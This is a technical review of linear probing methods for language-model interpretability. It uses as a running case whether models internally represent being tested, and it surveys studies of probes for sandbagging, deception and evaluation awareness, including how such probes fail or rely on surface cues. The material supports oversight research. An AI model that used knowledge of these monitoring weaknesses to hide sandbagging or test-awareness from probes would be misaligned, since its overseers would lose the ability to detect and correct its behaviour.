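An untrained network also combines words. Its attention heads move information between positions and its layers apply nonlinear functions, but it has learned nothing about language. Some experimenters randomize all the weights, while others keep the trained embeddings and randomize only the layers above them, which tests specifically what those layers learn in training.

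A probe can score high even when much or all of the model is untrained. Voita and Titov's tagging probe reached 95.7% accuracy on a version of ELMo with trained embeddings and random upper layers, compared with 97.8% on the fully trained model. (The description length of the labels differed more, at 294 kilobits compared with 192.) *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that sentiment probes on every layer of BERT clearly beat random guessing, but that none were statistically distinguishable from probes on randomly reinitialized copies. Probes for harmful prompts can also score high on checkpoints near the start of training. Truth probes, by contrast, score close to chance on an untrained model. Using statements about animals, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on a randomly initialized Llama-3.1-8B and 1.0 on the trained one.

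Probes can score above chance even on networks with random weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) attributes this to input embeddings, since tokens with similar embeddings remain similar after random projections. Ray Choudhury and Kalra point to the test data. In one English corpus, looking words up in the training set was enough to tag 90% of the test words. After they removed those words, the accuracy of a linear probe on trained BERT fell by 16%, to 80%. With random weights it fell by 59%, to 26%, so much of the random network's apparent skill had been memorization. Even with the cleaner data, a linear probe for whether two words are grammatically linked still did only slightly better, or no better, on trained BERT than on random BERT.

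Even when a probe scores clearly higher on a trained network than on one with random weights, training may only have made the network better at copying nearby words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its activation. In BERT's third layer, the probes identified the next word 62% of the time, compared with at most 12% from the input embeddings. A grammar probe could use this information about the context to work out the grammar itself. Similarly, a probe at the last token of a prompt might be detecting the word "evaluator", which attention has copied there. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that none of the usual baselines can rule this out, because nobody knows exactly how a trained activation differs from a random one.

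### Why random features are linearly decodable

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a mathematical reason to expect high scores from random networks. Suppose the target, for example an object's position in an image, equals a weighted average over all the random functions that a network's features could compute. A network with d random features contains a sample of d such functions. A probe can estimate the full average from this sample, much as a pollster estimates a national average, with an expected squared error of at most

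K²R² / d

Here K bounds the size of the features, and R is larger for targets that vary in a more complicated way. The features are random, but the probe's weights depend on the target. With enough features, a linear probe can therefore read any sufficiently smooth target, even though the network has learned nothing about it.

Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish this case from a stricter one, in which the factors of interest account for most of the variation in the activations. They propose three tests:

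- Reverse predictivity. Instead of predicting the factors from the activations, one predicts the activations from the factors and computes R², the share of variance explained. If k factors of variance 1 sit beside M unrelated entries of variance s², a forward probe is perfect but the reverse R² is only k/(k + s²M). With 2 factors and 98 unrelated entries of variance 1, that is 0.02.
- Spectral concentration. One finds the directions along which the activations vary most and checks whether the factors linearly predict positions along them.
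- Transfer to new conditions. One trains the probe in one setting and tests it in another, such as a different drawing style.

They first tried these tests in a simulation with two factors. A fixed random map turned each pair of values into 256 numbers, which entered a small network that was either left random or trained so that a linear readout could recover the factors. With random weights, the forward R² was already close to 1 at a width of about 100. At a width of 1,024, the networks differed as follows:

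| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained, no weight penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained, strong weight penalty | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The top two directions held 99.6% of the variance in the network trained with a penalty and 25% in the random network. Spectral concentration was near 1 for both trained networks at every width. For random networks it rose from 0.31 at width 64 to 0.71 at width 1,024, so it distinguished trained from random networks less clearly at large widths. Transfer also worked better in the trained networks, except when the random ones were very wide.

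Apart from the simulation, all the trained models were vision models, so the numbers may not carry over to language. In drawings with 12 known object positions, Meta's DINOv3-B/16 had a forward R² of 0.91, against 0.66 for random weights. The reverse values were 0.19 and 0.02. Between two drawing styles, the probe's predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.46 for the trained model and 0.10 for the random one. The random network's forward R² was only 0.33 before the experimenters tuned the probe's L2 penalty, because the network's features had a smaller range and the original penalty constrained the probe too much. Tuning the probe on the trained model and reusing those settings for the random baseline can therefore make the baseline score too low.

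Reverse predictivity can also mislead. On very simple images, random networks can score higher than trained ones, because their activations stay close to the pixels and the pixels contain little besides the factors. For a single factor, the reverse R² cannot exceed the share of the activations' variance that lies along their highest-variance direction. A language model's activations could encode very clearly that it is being tested and still give a tiny reverse R², because they must also encode the rest of the prompt. For a feature like that, transfer is the most useful of the three tests.

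### How powerful should a probe be?

Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most accurate probe available, however complex. Their reason is the inequality

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

where T is the label, R the activation, H(T) the uncertainty about the label, and H_q(T | R) the expected loss of probe q. Every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the probe found grammar in the activations or learned grammar itself, because the mutual information is the same either way.

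Hewitt and Liang want to know how much of the computation the model has already done. A powerful probe can obscure this by doing the computation itself. This may have happened with company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where their nonlinear probe often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural name. They suspect that the probe detected a plural and a name separately and combined the two. The linear probe made this mistake less often.

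The right probe depends on the claim. A linear probe's success is better evidence that the model has made a feature accessible, while a strong probe's failure is better evidence that the feature is absent. But no principled line separates weak probes from strong ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann know of no proof that any particular probe is too weak to learn a task by itself, and in their experiments the most restricted probes often failed to beat even embeddings without context.

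A powerful probe can also score well without memorizing. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from activations during its reasoning. A linear probe on single tokens reached 32% accuracy. A probe that used attention to combine many tokens reached 88%, but only 28% when trained on random labels. The evidence probably appears at particular tokens, so a probe that reads one position at a time often misses it.

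### Decodable combinations with no obvious use

Linear probes can also score well on features that a model has no apparent reason to compute. Researchers gave LLaMA-2-13B true and false statements about cities, half of them negated, each preceded by "Alice:" or "Bob:". They trained a probe for the XOR of two features, which is true when a statement either begins with "Alice" or contains "not", but not both. The probe's accuracy was perfect or nearly so at the final full stop in layer 14. Other arbitrary pairs of features gave similar results. In an early attempt to reproduce the effect on another model with product reviews, accuracy was at most 75% on the XOR and over 90% on the two individual features.

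When two features vary independently along two directions, their XOR cannot be linearly decoded from those directions alone, so something in the network must add a further direction. This could happen by chance, as with random features, but results from probes on a copy of the model with shuffled weights are evidence against that. Another possible cause is interference. If some attention heads carry both "Alice" and "not", the trace of one will differ slightly but regularly when the other is present, and a probe can exploit that difference. It is also possible that many useful features each correlate a little with the XOR, and the probe adds them up. Finally, the model may combine features in early layers because later layers might need any of the combinations. That is plausible for "not", which reverses the truth of a statement, but less so for an arbitrary word like "banana". The question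 remains unsettled, and several of these explanations may be true.

Such combinations can make a probe less reliable on new data. Let a be the feature of interest and b an unrelated one, both either 1 or −1. Suppose the activation has one entry equal to a and another equal to s·ab, where s is the relative strength of the combination. If b is always 1 in training, the two entries rise and fall together and the difference of means points along (1, s). The probe's score is then

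a · (1 + s²b)

When b changes to −1, the score falls from (1 + s²)a to (1 − s²)a. If s = 1, the score becomes 0 and the probe can only guess. If s = 0.5, the score falls from 1.25a to 0.75a, which may still be enough for the probe to classify correctly. In LLaMA-2-13B, "not" and "Alice" showed up in the first and third directions of greatest variance, and their XOR showed up only from the sixth onward. Such combinations are weak, which may be why probes often transfer despite them.

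The correct label for the evaluator prompts is an XOR of the noun and the negation. A linear probe might therefore label even the negated prompts correctly by reading one of many incidental combinations of features, although the model may have no general notion of being tested. To distinguish such a combination from a general notion, an experimenter needs signs of testing that don't involve those nouns or the word "not".

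## Telling a cue-specific feature from an abstract one

Many different cues can indicate that a prompt is a test. The prompt may contain the words "AI evaluator", pose a multiple-choice question with lettered options, or describe an office where someone has left the administrator's password in an email. A cue-specific feature tracks only one of these cues, while an abstract feature tracks what they have in common. Either can give a probe a high score on new prompts that contain a cue from its training data. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to test the probe on a cue that was missing from that data.

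### Leaving one cue out

For each of the three cues, the experimenter collects test prompts and matching non-test prompts. The non-test versions are the same request from a "real user", the same question in ordinary prose, and the same email without the password. Each cue needs its own non-test prompts because, if all three shared the same ordinary chats, a probe that had only learned to recognize ordinary chats would transfer perfectly across the cues.

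The experimenter then trains a probe on each cue and tests it on all three. If the model has one shared feature, the AUROCs might look like this:

| Training cue (invented scores) | Test: "AI evaluator" | Test: multiple choice | Test: staged office |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI evaluator" | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Multiple choice | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Staged office | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Both cues other than the test cue | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

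If the model has three separate features, they might look like this:

| Training cue (invented scores) | Test: "AI evaluator" | Test: multiple choice | Test: staged office |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI evaluator" | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Multiple choice | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Staged office | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Both cues other than the test cue | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The two tables differ only in the scores on a cue left out of training. The scores for matching training and test cues are the same in both, so those scores alone could not distinguish the two models. Training one probe on all three cues together would not distinguish them either, because a linear probe can add up three separate directions and would score well on new prompts in both models.

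*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports a much larger matrix, for probes trained to identify which of five hidden concepts a model had acquired in fine-tuning. The researchers trained a probe under each of 16 combinations of fine-tuning and prompting and tested it under all the others. They interpreted high accuracy off the diagonal, where training and test conditions differ, as a sign that the concept leaves a trace that does not depend on one kind of prompt.

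### The abstraction score

The same comparison is possible on the directions themselves. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure how well a feature's direction in one context agrees with its direction in another. Their example is shape (square or circle) in two colours. For testing, the contexts could be two cues, with a difference of means for each:

u₁ = μ₁(test) − μ₁(user),  u₂ = μ₂(test) − μ₂(user)

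The abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between them,

α = u₁ · u₂ / (‖u₁‖ ‖u₂‖)

which is 1 if the directions agree, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

Yang and colleagues also show how α determines whether a probe transfers. Take u₁, scaled to length 1, as the probe and apply it to the second context. Along this direction the two class means lie α‖u₂‖ apart. With the threshold halfway between them, each mean is α‖u₂‖/2 from the threshold. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ₂, the error rate is about

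Φ(−α‖u₂‖ / 2σ₂)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Placing the threshold halfway requires some knowledge of the second context. The AUROC needs no threshold, and under the same assumptions it follows from d′ = α‖u₂‖/σ₂. If ‖u₂‖/σ₂ is 4 (an invented value), the results are:

| Abstraction score α | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 16% | 34% | 50% | 84% |
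| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The score also explains the earlier example, in which an activation had the entries a and s·ab. The direction for a is (1, s) when b is 1 and (1, −s) when b is −1, so α = (1 − s²)/(1 + s²). This is 0.6 when s = 0.5 and 0 when s = 1. In the simplified networks that Yang and colleagues analyse, only an XOR component of this kind can lower the score.

They tried the idea on Google's Gemma 4 E2B with 18 language contrasts, such as English against Spanish, each with 80 word pairs like "man" and "hombre". Their theory predicts that the nonlinear functions inside a network weaken abstraction, so they switched one off just before the layer they probed. The abstraction score rose for all 18 contrasts. Transfer improved or stayed the same for 17, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

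A low cosine is easy to overinterpret. Transfer depends on α‖u₂‖/σ₂, so a strong feature can transfer well at a small α. If ‖u₂‖/σ₂ were 20 in the table above, an α of 0.2 would give an error rate of only 2%. Small samples also push the cosine toward zero. Suppose the true difference between the class means has length 4, the activations have 4,096 entries with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and there are 16 prompts per class. The noise in the estimated difference then has a squared length of about 4,096 × (1/16 + 1/16) = 512. Two independent estimates of the same direction would have a cosine of about 16/(16 + 512), or 0.03. An experimenter can check for this by splitting the prompts for one cue in half and comparing the directions estimated from each half. If the cosine between those is also low, a low cosine between cues is weak evidence that their directions differ.

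### Benchmark format and the context of a test

Researchers who study whether models recognize tests often train probes on benchmark questions and real users' messages. These differ in format as well as in purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a two-by-two design on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

- Tests in benchmark format were questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.
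- Tests in casual format were opening lines from MuTual, a dataset of dialogues for testing reasoning.
- User prompts in casual format were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. Devbunova chose them to match the lengths of the benchmark questions.
- User prompts in benchmark format were ShareGPT messages that another model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

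The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual user prompts. The paired probe was trained on 80% of the prompts from all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Probe | Benchmark questions | Casual tests | Casual user prompts | User prompts in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
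| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications tracked prompt format in every group. Tone did not matter: when user prompts were rewritten in an academic style with their structure unchanged, the probe still classified almost none of them as tests. Results at other layers were similar.

That is strong evidence that a high score at separating benchmark questions from chats does not establish an abstract feature, but weaker evidence that the probe found only format. A multiple-choice question with four lettered options looks like a test even if a user wrote it. A model that represents testing in general might well misclassify it, as a person would, and an accurate probe would reproduce the mistake. The casual tests should distinguish the two explanations, but it is unclear what in the opening line of a MuTual dialogue would reveal that it is a test. The percentages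 also depend on a fixed threshold, so the standard probe could have ranked every casual test above every casual user prompt and still classified none of them as tests.

Devbunova takes the paired probe's success as a sign that it learned the underlying concept. But the probe was tested on the same four groups it was trained on, so it may have learned to recognize four datasets. The better test used prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks that neither probe had seen. Both probes classified all 920 prompts as ordinary use. These prompts are plainly worded harmful requests that a user could also send, so this failure does not show that the model lacks the feature, and Devbunova does not claim that it does.

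### When the dataset is the label

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one for deduction (LogiQA 2.0), one for induction (ARC-Challenge) and one for abduction, the search for the best explanation (αNLI). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Each type came from a single dataset, so a probe for the dataset necessarily reached 100% too.

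Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to predict the activations from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, and subtracted the predictions. A new probe on what remained was right about 33.5% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

The conclusion does not follow, because the dataset was among the things they removed. Subtracting what the dataset predicts makes the mean activations of the three datasets equal. Each dataset contains one reasoning type, so the means of the three reasoning types become equal too, and by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, a logistic probe then cannot tell the types apart. (The regression had a penalty, so the means may not have matched exactly.) The probe would have dropped to chance even if the model had a perfect abstract feature for deduction. Sahoo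 and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and they suggest removing only the number of options and the response length in future work. The number of options cannot fully explain the probe's original accuracy, since the probe stayed close to perfect on the two datasets with four options each.

The experiment therefore shows that the original 100% result is not evidence of separate reasoning types, but it does not show that the model lacks them. The paper's steering experiment does not settle this either. Pushing the activations from one type's mean toward another's helped no more than pushing them in random directions (p = 0.286), but the experiment covered at most 15 problems. With several datasets for each type, an experimenter could run a proper test by leaving one out.

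### Probes that read the announcement

Examples matched for format can still differ in vocabulary. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the positive examples for six probes are sentences where a model first mentions in its written reasoning that it may be facing a test. The negative examples are sentences of similar length and format from reasoning that contains no such remark. A probe cannot separate the two sets by layout, but it could still separate them by words about testing.

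*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, measures how much probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias depend on explicit cues in the text. The text often gives these behaviours away, for example in a system prompt that asks for them or in the model's reasoning. Filtering out these tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

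They also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models the AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. A score of 0.51 is what we would expect if the probe detected announcements of sandbagging. But the original models may still have a feature for sandbagging itself, which the probe didn't use because the announcements were a much clearer signal. Training may also have taught the new models to give wrong answers in a way that doesn't involve that feature.

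### Transfer between cues of testing

The best evidence for a shared feature of testing comes from probes whose training data had little in common with the test data. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained six kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The one that transferred best used short multiple-choice questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" Each question appeared once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No". "Yes" was option A in half the questions and option B in the other half. The probe was the average difference between the activations at the two answers.

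Nguyen and colleagues then applied this probe to part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, where the task is to distinguish test prompts from ordinary-use prompts. The probe's AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters, and 0.517 for random directions at the same layer. The best layer for each of the six kinds of probe scored between 0.642 and 0.829. These figures are somewhat too high because the researchers chose each layer by its score on this same dataset, but hardly by enough to explain the gap to the baselines.

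Both answers followed the same question in the same format, so the probe could not have learned from the labels that structured text means a test. The model must connect the answer "Yes" with features of real test prompts. An abstract feature of testing would explain that connection, but a looser association might too, such as one between agreeing and the wording of exam questions. The baselines do not include a word-frequency classifier, which might expose such a shortcut.

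On four sets of deception tests, the probe also classified 100% of insider trading prompts, 94% of sandbagging prompts and 81% of role-play prompts as tests, but only 37% of prompts in a set called AI Liar. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the short, realistic scenarios in AI Liar look more like ordinary use. Among real users' messages, the probe sometimes misclassified mathematical exercises as tests. These results fit both an abstract feature that relies on format as evidence and a feature for exam-like text. Either kind of feature could also explain Heidari and colleagues' transfer from "AI evaluator" to the honesty benchmark MASK.

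Results for deception are worse. A researcher tested probes on five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using honest and deceptive dialogues that Llama-3.3-70B had produced. The three sets of dialogues covered role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. When a probe was trained and tested on the same set, the average AUROC for each model was between 0.88 and 0.91. When it was tested on a different set from the one it was trained on, the average over 30 tests was 0.468.

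That average includes results far from chance. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models, so they consistently ranked the honest answers as more deceptive, and the abstraction score α was negative. (Probes for AI-written text can also reverse between collections of text.) One possible reason for the reversal on sandbagging is format, since the role-play was free dialogue and the sandbagging answers were multiple choice. Even the smallest model gave an AUROC of at least 0.99 within the sandbagging set, which also suggests a shortcut. The models were reading another model's deception, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when a model itself deceives.

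### Truth and negation

Research on truth offers the clearest example of a shared direction that a probe misses. Probes that learned from statements like "The city of Bhopal is in India" had failed on statements with "not", and some researchers concluded that the probes had found a feature that merely correlated with truth in the training data. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that two directions explain the failure. They approximate the activation for a statement as

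x ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for its dataset, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The direction t_P does so in affirmative statements and reverses in negated ones.

If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, this is the earlier example with the entries a and s·ab, where τ replaces a, p replaces b, and s is the length of t_P relative to t_G. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two directions. If t_G and t_P are equally long, this probe performs at chance on negated statements, although t_G would separate the true ones from the false ones well. When the training data contains both kinds of statement, t_P cancels out and the probe learns t_G.

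Bürger and colleagues tested this mainly on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, with statements about six topics such as cities, chemical elements and inventors. When they trained on both kinds of statement from five topics and tested on the sixth, ordinary logistic regression was right 94.5% of the time. Their own method, which uses t_G and corrects for negation and sentence length, was right 93.9% of the time. On a new type of statement that joined claims with "and" or "or", accuracy fell to 70% for logistic regression and 75% for their method.

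The last test used role-play scenarios, such as one in which the model is an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites and a buyer asks about insects. Bürger and colleagues' method correctly classified 95% of 104 clear lies and truthful replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. A direction found in simple statements about geography and chemistry also worked on lies that the model itself told, which is much better evidence of abstraction than accuracy on new cities.

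A model can have abstract and cue-specific features at the same time. After Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from the training activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so other features also tracked truth within that topic. The general direction also has a limited range. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found good transfer between short conversations that end on a lie, but poor transfer to some other formats.

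### Correct answers across tasks

Other experiments seem to show that there is no general direction. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. They then trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Probes trained on one of three factual question sets (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA) also worked on the other two, but most other transfers between datasets failed. The cosine between two probes was usually below 0.5, though it was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ. Pairs with higher cosines transferred better (correlation 0.59), so the cosine accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

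Later results support this. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), the directions for correct answers on three benchmarks had pairwise cosines no higher than 0.31 in any of five models, and mostly below 0.17. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest was 0.10. That is small, but well above the cosine of about 0.016 typical of two random directions with 4,096 entries, so the directions may still partly overlap.

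These findings do not contradict those on negation, because the studies used different labels. Bürger and colleagues used simple statements, most of which the model could probably judge, while Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers, including its mistakes. A model that miscalculates a sum may have no internal sign of the error. A probe for correct answers might then rely on whatever makes mistakes likely, such as an unfamiliar name in a factual question or a long calculation in arithmetic. Those cues could plausibly have separate directions, and factual questions could plausibly share one.

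### What failed transfer leaves open

Even a cosine of 0.2 does not exclude a useful shared feature. Suppose that every cue of testing shifts the activation by s along a shared direction and by c along a direction of its own. Suppose also that all these directions are perpendicular and that the activations vary with standard deviation 1 along each. The difference of means over k training cues contains the shared part in full, but each cue's own part only at strength c/k. On a new cue, the classes then lie

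d′ = s² / √(s² + c²/k)

apart. With the invented values s = 2 and c = 4, the cosine between any two cues is 4/20, or 0.2, and a probe tested on its own training cue has an AUROC of 0.999. On a new cue, the AUROC depends on how many cues were in the training data:

| Number of training cues | 1 | 2 | 6 | 16 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on a new cue | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

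A probe trained on one cue mostly finds that cue's own direction, because that direction is twice as strong as the shared one. An experimenter who saw an AUROC of 0.74 might conclude that the shared feature is weak, although the shared direction alone would give 0.92 for every cue. Training on many cues and testing on a new one is therefore a fairer test of the shared feature than training on one.

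Azizian and colleagues ran that test by training a probe on six datasets and applying it to the seventh. Its AUROC was substantially lower than that of a probe trained on the seventh. They also used labels from the seventh dataset to look for the best weighted sum of the six separate directions, but it fell short too, as did a nonlinear method with 16 small networks. These results are better evidence against a general direction than the low cosines, because combining datasets could have removed from the probe whatever was specific to each one.

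But the invented model predicts a shortfall too. In that model, a probe trained on six cues scores 0.86 on a new cue, while the new cue's own probe scores 0.999, and no other weighting of the six directions does better. The shortfall shows that each dataset has directions of its own. To find out whether the datasets also share a direction, the experimenter has to check whether the score on the new dataset is above chance and whether it rises as more datasets are added to the training data.

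Transfer can also fail because the label's meaning changes. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to grade texts by language learners. They used 6,049 texts in seven languages from nine collections, leaving out one collection at a time. They scored the probes with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which counts large errors more heavily than small ones.

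| Grader | New texts from familiar collections | Left-out collection |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, on average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Text length, sentence length and word length | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The scores of nonlinear probes fell as well. The baseline, which never uses the activations, also lost about a quarter of its score, so part of the drop must come from the data. For instance, some collections took their grades from several raters, and another took them from the level of the learner's course. But the probes' lead over the baseline also shrank, from 0.141 to 0.043, which is evidence against a general feature of proficiency.

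A model may have a general notion of being tested but not recognize a staged office as a sign of a test, and this could change during training. If the model doesn't recognize the sign, even an accurate probe for the general notion would fail on the staged offices. A probe trained on the staged offices could still succeed by detecting the password, so its success would not show that the model had recognized the test. One check is to ask the model directly whether the scenario looks like a test, although the question may suggest the answer.

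## How to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version

A base model may already represent that a prompt is a test, or it may learn to do so in post-training. To find out which, an experimenter can run the same probing experiment on both versions and compare the scores. The comparison is fair only if both models get the same texts in the same format, and the experimenter reads activations at matching token positions and fits the probes the same way.

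### Matching the prompts

An instruction-tuned model normally receives its input in a chat template, which adds special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends. A base model normally receives plain text. If the experimenter probes the last token of each input, that token is the marker that opens the assistant's turn in the tuned model, but an ordinary word or punctuation mark in the base model. Giving the base model the same template does not make the two positions comparable. If the marker never occurred in pretraining, the base model was not trained to collect information about the prompt there, whereas post-training trained the tuned model to start its answer from that position.

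Running both models in both formats exposes the problem:

| AUROC (invented) | Plain prompt, last word | Chat template, turn marker |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Tuned model | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Post-training seems to create the feature if both models are tested only with the chat template, but it changes almost nothing when both are given the plain prompt. Comparing the models in their usual formats, plain prompt for the base model (0.85) and chat template for the instruction-tuned one (0.93), mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the format.

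Laubrock's tests of post-training use the same plain prompt for the base and instruction-tuned models, and Laubrock marks any comparison between a plain and a templated prompt as confounded. Moving the question ahead of the text also changed the measured effect of post-training on the sensitivity of the models' answers. The average change was 0.30 d′, while the effect's average size was only 0.43.

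The plain prompt also has a drawback, because it is an unusual input for the tuned model. A probe would miss any feature that the tuned model computes only inside a conversation, so the tuned model's score is worth reporting in both the plain and chat formats.

The texts also need to match. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured the effects of changing the text and changing the model separately. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, on base models reading web text. The share of variance that it failed to reconstruct rose by about 5% when the base models read chats instead, and by another 2–3% when chat models read the same chats. An experiment that changed both at once would have blamed the model for a difference that came mostly from the text. (The Qwen2.5 models showed little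 change at either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. "Base" therefore does not always mean that a model has never seen a chat.)

When an experiment needs the chat template, the experimenter has to choose a substitute position for reading activations in the base model. Galichin and colleagues put a line break between the instruction and the response and read the activation there. Another option is to read the activation at the last word of the user's message in both models. The template markers after that word cannot affect its activation, because attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, but the opening markers and any system message still can.

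### Matching the probes

Activations tend to be larger in the tuned model, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) observed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. An L2 penalty constrains a probe more when the activations are smaller, as happened with Kutluozen and colleagues' random network. Using the same penalty strength for both models would therefore put the base model at a disadvantage. Laubrock standardizes each checkpoint with the means and standard deviations of its own training folds, which removes differences in scale and offset. Laubrock also chooses the penalty strength by the same cross-validation procedure for every model.

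The comparison also requires a rule for choosing which layer to probe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* chose each probe's layer by its held-out score on the original model and kept that layer for the fine-tuned one. This avoids picking a layer because it scores well in the fine-tuned model, but it would favour the original model in a comparison of scores. Probing both models at a relative depth fixed in advance avoids favouring either.

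The result can also depend on the number of training labels. If a feature is faint in the base model, a probe might need 10,000 labels to find it, but only 100 in the tuned model. With 100 labels, the base model would seem to lack the feature. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) avoids this problem by plotting the error of truth probes against the number of labels for the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo-3. The base model's error was higher at every number of labels tested, so the gap was not specific to one training-set size.

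### Separate probes and moved probes

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) distinguishes a refit probe, trained anew at each checkpoint, from a frozen probe, trained once and applied unchanged. Refit probes show whether the feature is linearly decodable in each model, but not whether the two models encode it along the same direction, or even whether both probes found the same feature. A frozen probe tests whether the direction learned at one checkpoint still decodes the feature at another.

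The two can disagree completely. In this invented example, post-training turns the activation space by 90 degrees:

| Prompt (invented) | Base activation | Tuned activation | Base probe's score on the tuned activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax question, AI evaluator | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | −1 |
| Poem request, AI evaluator | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Tax question, real user | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −1 |
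| Poem request, real user | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | 1 |

The difference of means points along (1, 0) in the base model and along (0, 1) in the tuned model. Each probe has an AUROC of 1 in its own model and 0.5 in the other. In the tuned model, the base probe separates the prompts by task instead. Standardizing the coordinates does not improve the transfer. An experimenter who used only the frozen base probe might conclude that post-training had erased the feature, although the tuned model encodes it just as clearly as before.

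Testing each model's probe on the other model can reveal more than testing in only one direction. Suppose a base model encodes the feature in one coordinate, with class means 2 apart and noise of standard deviation 1. Post-training leaves that coordinate unchanged and adds a second one, with class means 4 apart and the same noise.

| AUROC (calculated from invented numbers) | Tested on base model | Tested on tuned model |
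|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on base model | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on tuned model | 0.74 | 0.999 |

The base probe works equally well in both models. The tuned probe relies mostly on the new coordinate, which contains only noise in the base model, so it does much worse there. Someone who tried only the tuned probe on the base model would underestimate what the base model encodes.

Laubrock trains a probe on each checkpoint, tests it on the other, and calculates the loss in d′ compared with a probe trained and tested on the same checkpoint. The transfer deficit is this loss averaged over both directions. The average would hide the asymmetry between directions in the table.

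A small deficit is also uninformative when the task is too easy. On Laubrock's textbook summaries, probes that read the text tokens reached the highest measurable d′ in 89% of model-layer combinations. In those cases, a direction could change considerably without lowering the score. The short chat messages were a more meaningful test because the probes were far from perfect on them.

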